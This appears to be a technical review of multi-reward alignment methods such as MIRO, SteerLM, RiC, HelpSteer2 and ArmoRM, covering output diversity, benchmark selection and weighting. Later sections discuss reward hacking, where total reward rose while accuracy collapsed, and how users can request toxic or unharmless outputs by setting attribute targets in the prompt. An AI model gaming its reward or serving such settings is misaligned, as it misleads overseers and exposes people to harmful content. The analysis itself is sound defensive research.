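In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that training on a sum of rewards can improve one much more than the others. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four equally weighted rewards and compared its images with the original model's. The tuned model's images scored higher on HPS for 83 per cent of prompts, but on each of the other three rewards for only 47 to 52 per cent. Only 13 per cent of its images improved on all four. One of those other three rewards, HP, predicts human choices more accurately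 than HPS (88 against 73 per cent). HP was also just as easy to raise when trained alone, so differences in scale between the rewards probably contributed to the imbalance.

Ba and colleagues also tried something closer to a target vector. They generated 50 images per prompt with the original model to estimate how high each reward could go for that prompt, then trained the model to minimize

Σₖ (targetₖ − scoreₖ)²

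This balanced the rewards better, with the win rate on HPS falling to 61 per cent and the rate on HP rising from 52 to 57 per cent. However, the share of images that improved on all four rewards fell to 11 per cent, and the share that got worse on all four doubled to about 7 per cent. Separate targets did not help by these measures, even when each prompt had its own.

Their preferred method moves groups of images towards the best combinations of scores found for each prompt, and drops a reward when GPT-4o detects that it is causing collapse. It raised the share that improved on all four to 17 per cent. Human judges preferred its images to those from a weighted sum 80 per cent of the time, and to those from separate targets 69 per cent. This suggests that people would prefer images from separate targets to those from the sum, though the judges did not compare those two.

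### How far the results apply to text

Dufour and colleagues name RiC as the language-model method most similar to theirs. When the weights are equal, RiC's default rule also sets every reward target to its maximum. The result with the lower aesthetic target is therefore a good reason to test moderate targets in text, particularly for attributes that a response can satisfy without answering the question.

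Harmlessness is the obvious candidate because a stock refusal can score well on it, much as an attractive picture scores well on Aesthetic Score. Lee and colleagues found needless refusals, which supports the analogy, but the models they studied follow weights rather than targets, so the finding does not show that a lower harmlessness target would fix the problem.

The size of the effect may not carry over to language models. SteerLM and RiC sample without MIRO's guidance step, and SteerLM's responses often fell short of the request, so an extreme target might do less harm. Training from scratch seems to matter less. When Dufour and colleagues added MIRO's conditioning only for the last 50,000 of 500,000 training steps, the model reached an aesthetic score of 6.22 and a GenEval score of 56, close to the full model's results. Language models usually learn to follow scores at a similarly late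 stage.

The closest comparisons in language models each cover part of MIRO's test. HelpSteer removed one attribute at a time from a conditioned model but did not reduce the vector to a single score. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* compared training on one reward with training on two, but it used reinforcement learning and did not give the model a vector. A full counterpart would train one language model on a single score and another on several, using the same data, and then vary each target separately. Mathematics problems with known answers could replace GenEval, and a score for style or politeness could serve as the easily satisfied attribute. Testing open-ended advice would require human judges, because no automatic check of a good answer is as direct as counting the objects in a picture.

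## Whether diversity survives

MIRO's benchmarks measured the quality of its images but not how much they vary. Dufour and colleagues claim that the method preserves diversity and offer a proof, but the proof concerns variety across all vectors together. It does not guarantee variety among the images a user gets by always requesting the same vector.

### Splitting variety into two parts

Entropy measures variety in bits. Eight equally likely responses have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them. For a single prompt, let Y be the response and S the score vector. Then

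H(Y) = H(Y|S) + I(Y;S)

- H(Y) is the total variety when S changes from one response to the next.
- H(Y|S) is the variety left for someone who already knows S, averaged over the values of S. This is the average within-setting diversity.
- I(Y;S), the mutual information, is how much a response reveals about S. It is zero if the model ignores the vector, and it grows as the settings become easier to tell apart.

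Suppose the data contain eight equally likely responses to a prompt. The table shows three ways their scores might group them, with variety measured in bits.

| Responses that share a vector | Within settings | Across settings | At the top vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has top scores on everything, seven share another vector | 2.46 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Each has its own vector | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Four have top scores on everything, four share another vector | 2 | 1 | 2 |

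Total diversity is 3 bits in every row, but in the first two rows, a user who always requests the top vector gets the same response every time. In the first row, average within-setting diversity is high even though the most popular setting has none, because the average weights each vector by how often it occurs in the data. If nine in ten requests were for the top vector and the rest for the other one, total diversity across all users would fall from 3 bits to 0.75.

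### What MIRO's theorem guarantees

The diversity theorem in the MIRO paper concerns a model that has learned the distribution of images x for every caption c and score vector s. Averaging over the vectors, each weighted by its frequency in the data, recovers the data distribution:

Σₛ p(s|c) · p(x|c, s) = p(x|c)

The total entropy therefore equals that of the data. This follows from the rules of probability and would hold even if the scores were random numbers. It guarantees that the model can still produce every kind of image in the data at some setting, but it doesn't guarantee any variety at a particular setting. All three rows of the table satisfy this equality.

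Rare vectors hardly affect the total entropy. If one image in a million has a certain vector, the model could produce the same image every time a user requests that vector, and the total entropy would barely change. By default, MIRO requests the top bin on all seven rewards, a vector that may be about that rare.

The theorem's last part predicts less variety at the top vector than at the bottom one. Dufour and colleagues assume that high-scoring images resemble each other because they share features such as balanced lighting, while low-scoring images can fail in many ways. They present the difference as a choice for the user, who can request moderate scores to get more variety. The assumption is plausible, but it implies that their default setting produces the least variety.

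The same is true in their own illustration, which has several clusters of images and a reward that falls with distance from one favoured cluster. Maximizing the reward with a weak KL penalty leaves only the favoured cluster. The conditioned model keeps all the clusters, each under its own score, but requesting the highest score produces only the favoured cluster, just as maximization does.

The theorem also leaves out MIRO's guidance step, which reduces variety further. If two images are equally likely before guidance and one is 32 times as likely as the other afterwards, the entropy of the choice between them falls from 1 bit to 0.2 bits.

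Perfect conditioning without guidance may reduce the variety of long texts only slightly. If all ordinary responses are equally likely and a fraction p of them meets a request, conditioning on the request lowers the entropy by log₂(1/p) bits, which is also the KL divergence from the original distribution. If one response in a thousand meets the request, the entropy falls by about 10 bits. A 200-token response with 1 bit of entropy per token would keep about 190 of its 200 bits. However, 10 bits is also enough to select one idea from a thousand, so the user might get the same idea in many different wordings.

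### Why maximizing a score narrows the output

GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse* that the loss of variety comes from the objective itself and not from a failure to optimize it. Mode collapse means that a model produces only one or a few of the kinds of output it could produce. The argument is easiest to follow by comparing two responses under the exact solution of the RLHF objective:

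log[π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x)] = log[π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term disappears and β has no effect. If the reference model writes one of two correct answers a hundredth as often as the other, that ratio stays the same after training. If the rewards differ even slightly, a small β magnifies the difference. Good answers can therefore disappear because they were rare to begin with or because they scored slightly lower.

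GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not prevent collapse under common settings. The strength of the penalty, β, matters more, and a large enough β keeps the output varied but lowers the reward.

Dufour and colleagues make the stronger but false claim that maximizing a reward with a KL penalty always reduces entropy unless the reward is constant. Suppose the reference model gives a stock reply 90 per cent of the time and a better reply 10 per cent of the time. If the better reply's reward is higher by 2.2β, the trained model gives each reply half the time, and entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. Their proof equates the new entropy with the old entropy minus the KL divergence, which is correct when all responses are equally likely under the reference model, but not in general. With the same rewards and a much smaller β, the trained model would almost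 always give the better reply, and entropy would fall again.

Conditioning does not always preserve more variety than maximization, either. If the best of the same eight equally likely responses has a reward of 1 and the others 0, maximization leaves 2.9 bits of variety at β = 1 and 0.4 bits at β = 0.2, while conditioning on the top score leaves none.

Conditioning preserves more diversity than maximization when several good responses share a label. Suppose four equally likely responses score 9.1, 9.4, 9.7 and 10, and the top bin covers scores of 9 and above. Conditioning on the top bin returns each response a quarter of the time, so the entropy is 2 bits. Maximization with β = 0.1 returns the highest-scoring response 95 per cent of the time, which reduces the entropy to 0.3 bits.

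The diversity of responses at each setting thus depends partly on how coarse the labels are. SteerLM has ten levels for each attribute, while RiC's scores can take about 80 values, so each value covers fewer responses. Adding attributes also divides the data into smaller groups. Precise control over many attributes therefore leaves fewer examples, and usually less variety, at each setting.

A model that follows a weight vector has no such bins, and it can collapse separately at every setting.

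### Measurements after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues (2023) provided the main early evidence on text in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared models after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF on summarization and instruction following. They measured diversity among responses to the same prompt and, separately, among responses to different prompts.

The experiments measured diversity using distinct n-grams, the share of short word sequences in a set of texts that are not repeats, and distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, among other measures. RLHF handled unfamiliar prompts better than supervised fine-tuning did, but it substantially reduced the variety of responses to the same prompt. The experiments predate most of the conditioned models and tested none of them, so whether conditioning might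 solve this problem remains untested there.

### What papers on conditioned models measured

The main results for SteerLM, MIRO and the weight-conditioned models from 2026 don't measure how much responses to one prompt differ at a fixed vector. SteerLM's main test used one vector and measured the quality of the answers. Dufour and colleagues report no diversity metric for MIRO at all, although they say optimizing a single reward harms diversity. They could have tested the claim directly by sampling many images per caption at the default vector and measuring how much the images differ.

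Yang and colleagues judged RiC by its Pareto fronts. In the offline stage, they keep both good and bad responses, as MIRO does. In the online stage, however, they apply the same filter to the original data and the model's own samples, which removes examples with low scores on every reward from that round of training. MIRO's theorem requires the full data distribution, so it would not apply to RiC after this stage even if the model learned perfectly.

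The collapse rate that Gu and colleagues measured for RiC is related to diversity, but it counts repeated phrases within a single response, so a model could give the same fluent answer every time and still have a collapse rate of zero.

Xie and colleagues come closest with a metric called conditional reward dispersion. For each weight vector, they calculate the determinant of the reward scores' covariance matrix, then average the determinants over all the weight vectors. They treat lower values as better.

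| Method | Safety, two rewards | Assistant, two rewards | Assistant, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| RiC | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| MO-ODPO | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| MI-EPO | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

RiC has the widest spread of scores in all three tests. Its text may be more varied, or it may follow the requested setting less closely. Scores are an imperfect measure of variety, since two very different recipes can have the same helpfulness score, and two nearly identical ones can have different scores if only one contains a dangerous error. If the covariance of the scores is calculated over all the test prompts together, it also includes differences between easy and difficult prompts.

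Even as a measure of reward spread, the determinant is hard to read. For two rewards it equals

σ₁² · σ₂² · (1 − ρ²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. The drop from 0.62 for MO-ODPO to 0.29 for MI-EPO in the safety test would correspond to a 17 per cent decrease in each standard deviation if the correlation stayed the same. The determinant could also fall because the two rewards became more correlated, with no change in how much either one varied.

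MI-EPO is designed to increase the mutual information between responses and weights. Xie and colleagues use the entropy identity, with weights in place of scores, to argue that this encourages diversity. Mutual information is a lower bound on total variety, but it can increase while the total stays the same if variety within settings falls by an equal amount. This happens between the first and second rows of the table of eight responses, where variety across settings rises from 0.54 bits to 3 and variety within settings falls to zero.

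Greater mutual information is not always desirable either. Many factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, should get nearly the same answer at every preference setting. Training that makes responses differ between settings discourages the model from giving the same response at several of them, even when that response is the best choice at each.

### Why a wide Pareto front can hide stock answers

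He and colleagues measure diversity as the distance between average scores. For humor and helpfulness, MOC scores 1.44, RiC 1.26, MORLHF 1.06 and Rewarded Soups 1.01. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC scores 1.60 and RiC 1.36. MOC's weights therefore have a larger effect on average scores, which is useful evidence of control.

The width of a Pareto front does not measure how varied the text is. Suppose a model has memorized one answer per prompt for each of eleven weightings. If the answers range from very cautious to very helpful, the front is wide, but the model has zero bits of diversity at any given weighting. A model that ignores the weights and chooses among 1,000 equally likely answers has about 10 bits of diversity at every weighting, but its front is a single point because its average scores never change.

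The distance between points also depends on which weightings the researchers test. If scores changed linearly with the weights, MORLHF's five weightings would give an average distance 20 per cent larger than the other methods' eleven, even if the models behaved the same. This probably made MORLHF look slightly more diverse than it would have at the same eleven weightings.

Hypervolume has the same limitation. Xie and colleagues and He and colleagues both describe a larger hypervolume as a sign of diversity, which is correct for trade-offs between average rewards. But a method can also enlarge its hypervolume by finding one better stock answer for each setting.

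### A direct measurement

Language models assign a probability to everything they write, so researchers can estimate both parts of the entropy identity directly. For prompt x and vector s, they would sample n responses and calculate

−(1/n) · Σᵢ log₂ π(yᵢ|x, s)

This estimates the entropy, in bits, of the responses at that vector. To estimate the total entropy, researchers would sample responses at many vectors and replace each probability in the formula with its average over those vectors. The mutual information between the vector and the response is the total entropy minus the average entropy at a fixed vector.

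This method counts two paraphrases as different responses, so a test would also need to measure differences in meaning. It could use the average distance between the responses' embeddings, or the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a sample from the similarities between them. The Vendi score is 1 for ten copies of one answer and 10 for ten answers with nothing in common.

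The most informative comparison would use a moderate vector, the top vector, and the same base model fine-tuned on the same data without scores. Adding a model trained by RLHF to the same average reward would show whether conditioning on reward preserves more variety than maximizing it does. Judges would also need to check response quality, because random text scores high on all of these measures.

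## Who sets the vector, and how it becomes one score again

A conditioned model offers different trade-offs only if someone changes the vector. Developers often turn the separate scores back into one, either by settling on a single vector or by adding up the outputs of a multi-attribute reward model before training.

### Fixed defaults

SteerLM's main test used one vector, and *HelpSteer2* also chose one default. The earlier HelpSteer used the top score of 4 for complexity and verbosity, but *HelpSteer2* lowered both to 2. Responses in the newer dataset were about three times as long on average (1,493 characters against 497). The paper reports that the lower settings gave better answers but doesn't publish a comparison. What a target score means depends on the labeled data, so a default that suits one version of a model can be wrong for the next.

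A fixed default removes the variety that comes from changing the vector, and it applies one trade-off to every prompt. Using one trade-off is less of a problem when the scores account for context. *HelpSteer2*'s annotators rated verbosity relative to what the prompt called for, so a target of 2 can suit both a yes-or-no question and a request for an essay. A fixed target still limits how far an attribute moves, since a model that follows a verbosity target of 2 isn't pushed toward 0 or 4.

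### Choosing a vector by benchmark

Suppose a team tries n vectors, runs a benchmark on each and keeps the winner. Let πⱼ be the model's behaviour at vector j, and let π̄ be the equal mixture of all n behaviours. Since πⱼ makes up 1/n of the mixture, no response can be more than n times as likely under πⱼ as under π̄. Whichever vector wins,

KL(πⱼ ‖ π̄) ≤ log n

Best-of-n sampling, which over-optimizes a proxy when n is large, selects about as strongly as choosing among preference vectors does. With 100 options, the divergence is 3.6 nats for best-of-n sampling and at most 4.6 nats for choosing a vector.

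However, best-of-n sampling chooses a response for each prompt separately, while a sweep chooses one vector for all of them. The limit of 4.6 nats therefore applies to all the answers together. By comparison, taking the best of 100 responses to each of the 160 prompts in MT Bench would add up to about 580 nats. A sweep can exploit a judge's mistakes mainly when they recur across prompts. For example, if the judge overrates long answers, the verbosity setting controls the feature it overrates.

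Benchmarks contain recurring mistakes. MT Bench's original judge, an early GPT-4, graded answers to coding, mathematics and reasoning questions against reference answers it had written itself. *HelpSteer2* found that 13 of these 30 reference answers were wrong, corrected them and switched to a newer judge. A team that had tried several preference vectors on the original version and kept the one with the best score would have selected partly for agreement with the errors.

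The winning setting's score also overstates its quality on average. Suppose the settings' true quality and the benchmark's error each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The top scorer of 10 settings will then score about 2.2 points above the average setting, but only 1.1 points of that lead is quality. With 100 settings, the lead is about 3.5 points, of which 1.8 is quality. MIRO's aesthetic target of 0.625 came from a small sweep of this kind. Testing the winner on new prompts removes the error from the choice of prompts, but not a bias in the judge.

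*HelpSteer2*'s five attributes, with five levels each, allow 3,125 vectors, which raises the limit to 8 nats. Neighbouring vectors produce similar answers, so the real figure is probably much lower. But teams also use benchmarks to choose between checkpoints, and twenty checkpoints with 50 vectors each make 1,000 candidates for the same benchmark. The team is then optimizing a single score again, and how much correctness counts relative to brevity depends on the benchmark's judge.

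### The weights in HelpSteer2

The reward models in *HelpSteer2* output five scores, but RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of responses, requires one score per response to decide which is better. *HelpSteer2* therefore also searched for the weights that gave the best results on this benchmark. To train a language model, it used a sum with fewer terms, called the goodness score. The last column gives the agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

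| Attribute | 70B model, RewardBench | 340B model, RewardBench | 70B model, training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | – | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | – | 0.55 |

The paper prints the 340B model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", which must be a misprint for 0.3.

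The negative weight penalizes verbosity. In the 70B model's total, one extra point of verbosity lowers the score as much as losing half a point of correctness. The sign came from a search for weights that raised accuracy on RewardBench, not from a decision about how long answers should be. Other things being equal, a language model trained on the five-part total would score higher the shorter its answers were, whereas the default target vector sets verbosity to 2.

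The reported accuracies, 88.8 per cent for the 70B model and 92.0 for the 340B, were measured on RewardBench, the same benchmark used to fit the weights. With only five weights fitted to nearly 3,000 pairs, chance should have inflated the accuracies only slightly, but any systematic bias in RewardBench would carry over into the weights. The difference between the two models' weights for helpfulness may mean little. Annotators' ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the total score.

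That correlation also makes the goodness score close to a single attribute. In the annotators' ratings, the standard deviation is about 1.8 for the weighted sum of helpfulness and correctness, but only about 0.3 for the coherence term. Most responses were already coherent, with an average rating of 3.6 out of 4. Training a policy on this total gives it almost no separate incentive to stay coherent.

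### ArmoRM's learned weights

A reward model can also choose different weights for each prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which predicts 19 scores, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and code readability, drawn from eight datasets. ArmoRM keeps similar scores separate when the ratings came from different judges, so helpfulness appears twice, once as rated by people and once as rated by GPT-4.

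A small network called the gate takes the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. This is meant to let safety count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all for a math problem. The researchers trained the gate on pairs of responses to choose weights that give the preferred response in each pair the higher total.

Most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity, and non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias that the scores share. ArmoRM therefore corrects each score rᵢ before weighting it:

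rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose

Here r_verbose is the predicted verbosity rating, and the researchers chose each λᵢ so that rᵢ′ had no correlation with r_verbose on a reference dataset. They used rank correlation. With ordinary correlation, a score that had a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity and the same spread would need a λ of 0.6. The final reward is

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · rᵢ′

where gᵢ(x) is the gate's weight for score i on prompt x. In total, verbosity receives an extra weight of −Σᵢ gᵢ(x)λᵢ, so ArmoRM can end up with a length penalty much like *HelpSteer2*'s, except that it varies with the prompt.

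The correction holds on average for the responses in the reference data. R may still depend on length in responses unlike those, which strong optimization produces. The correction can also penalize length on prompts that need a long answer.

R combines the 19 scores into one number, so a language model trained on R is again optimizing a single score. The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so the model cannot shift them by changing its current answer. In a conversation, though, the prompt includes earlier turns, so a model trained over whole conversations could learn to steer towards topics where high scores are easy to get.

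Wang and colleagues argue that separate scores help prevent reward hacking. If 60 per cent of a response's score came from length and 40 per cent from helpfulness, a developer could see the problem and base the score on helpfulness alone. But this works only if the helpfulness score is free of length bias, and their finding about verbosity suggests that it often is not.

The ArmoRM experiments measured only RewardBench accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from and 89.3 for *HelpSteer2*'s much larger 340B model. ArmoRM was also trained on additional data, and the paper does not test the gate or the verbosity correction separately. The result is good evidence that ArmoRM ranks ordinary responses well, but the claim that it protects against over-optimization is untested because the researchers did not train a language model against it.

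### Watching, lowering and leaving out scores

Separate scores can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the total. In Yuan and colleagues' collapsed mathematics run, the total reward rose while accuracy fell by about two-thirds. Testing the model on 100 independent problems before and after the collapse would have shown a drop of about three standard errors. But accuracy fell within only five training steps, so a team that tested every 50 steps would have found the drop too late to prevent it.

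In a milder example, *HelpSteer2*'s PPO run on the goodness score raised MT Bench from 7.96 to 8.13 but lowered TruthfulQA, even though correctness had the largest weight in that reward. The researchers could see the drop only because they measured correctness separately and with a held-out measure. Monitoring only the training scores would miss an error that raises all of them together.

Once a developer has found the problem, there may be a better fix than changing the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends scaling rewards for behaviour by how correct the answer is, much like the gating that Li and colleagues propose. This stopped the reward hacking in the guide's own project, and it worked because the correctness score, F1, gives partial credit. If nearly every attempt scored zero, the gate would block the other rewards too. In that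 case, the guide suggests doing supervised training first, giving partial credit or using easier problems. This is one team's experience, not a controlled comparison.

A conditioned model also lets a developer lower a suspect target without retraining. MIRO has measured evidence that this can help, while *HelpSteer2* only reports that its lower verbosity and complexity settings helped. How much compute this saves depends on how much is needed to build the conditioned model. On computers with eight GPUs each, SteerLM 2.0 took 1,184 hours, mostly because of inefficient text generation, whereas the PPO run took 32, not counting the fine-tuning before it. With the compute used for SteerLM 2.0, a developer could repeat the PPO run with more than 30 different weightings.

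Leaving out a discredited score is harder than lowering it. If the model saw every score in training, a prompt with one missing is unfamiliar. For a discredited score k, the correct procedure is to average over its possible values:

p(y | x, s₋ₖ) = Σ p(sₖ | x, s₋ₖ) · p(y | x, s₋ₖ, sₖ)

The sum runs over the values of sₖ, and s₋ₖ stands for the other requested scores. In practice, the developer would draw a plausible value of sₖ for each request. Always requesting the average value is simpler, but it still makes the model select on the discredited score. The developer could also hide scores at random during training, so the model learns to work without them.

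### Targets set by users

A model that can produce high scores on request can usually produce low ones too, because it learns what a low score looks like from the bad responses in its training data. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could ask RiC for harmful combinations, such as high helpfulness with low harmlessness, and they regard this as a problem for all conditional training. They did not test how much harm users could obtain this way. In the closest measurement, requesting toxicity from SteerLM raised its average toxicity only slightly. A small average increase can still include a few very toxic responses, and a model that follows its targets more closely would be riskier.

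RiC turns a weight of zero into the lowest target for that attribute. A user who puts all the weight on helpfulness, meaning only that it matters most, therefore unintentionally requests the least harmless answer available.

Dong and colleagues see low scores as useful in some settings. They criticize earlier methods for producing only high-reward responses, when a realistic video-game character may need to be toxic. NVIDIA advertised SteerLM to game developers on this basis, with sliders for attributes such as humor, creativity and toxicity that let one model play several characters. *HelpSteer2* used randomly chosen attribute values to generate some of the responses that annotators rated, so that the dataset would cover more styles.

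The game's developer chooses the character's toxicity, and the player only reads the result. A chatbot that exposes the same setting lets the user choose it. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 8B Chat SteerLM* model card, the prompt gives each property, including toxicity, a whole-number value from 0 to 4, so anyone who controls the full prompt can set it.

### Filters and locked attributes

Yang and colleagues recommend additional checks and filters, and *HelpSteer2* recommends NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for moderating a model's inputs and outputs. Neither paper tests these remedies on a conditioned model. A service could reject harmful vectors before they reach the model. Because the scores are part of the prompt, it would also have to stop users from typing score markers into their messages.

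A filter on the output covers both routes. It should not rely on the reward model that labelled the training data, because it would then miss the same harmful responses that the model overrated in training. Repeated attempts also make the filter less effective. If it misses each harmful response with an independent probability of 5 per cent, a user who generates 20 harmful responses has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

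The other remedy is to restrict which attributes users may set. Dong and colleagues left hate speech and personal information out of SteerLM's vector because nobody should ever request them. However, the model can still learn to produce this content because they trained it on the unfiltered Open Assistant conversations. If 2 per cent of the training responses with the requested scores contained personal information, a perfectly trained model would include it in 2 per cent of its own responses. Including the attribute in the vector and locking it at zero would reduce this, to the extent that its labels were accurate.

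Operators could lock toxicity in the same way for chatbot users and let game developers set it. In RiC, a minimum harmlessness target would prevent a weight of zero from being treated as a request for harmful responses. These controls work only while the operator runs the model. Dong and colleagues published a 13-billion-parameter SteerLM model on Hugging Face, and anyone who runs their own copy can set every attribute. Removing toxic responses from the training data would limit those users too, but it would also remove much of what the game developers wanted.
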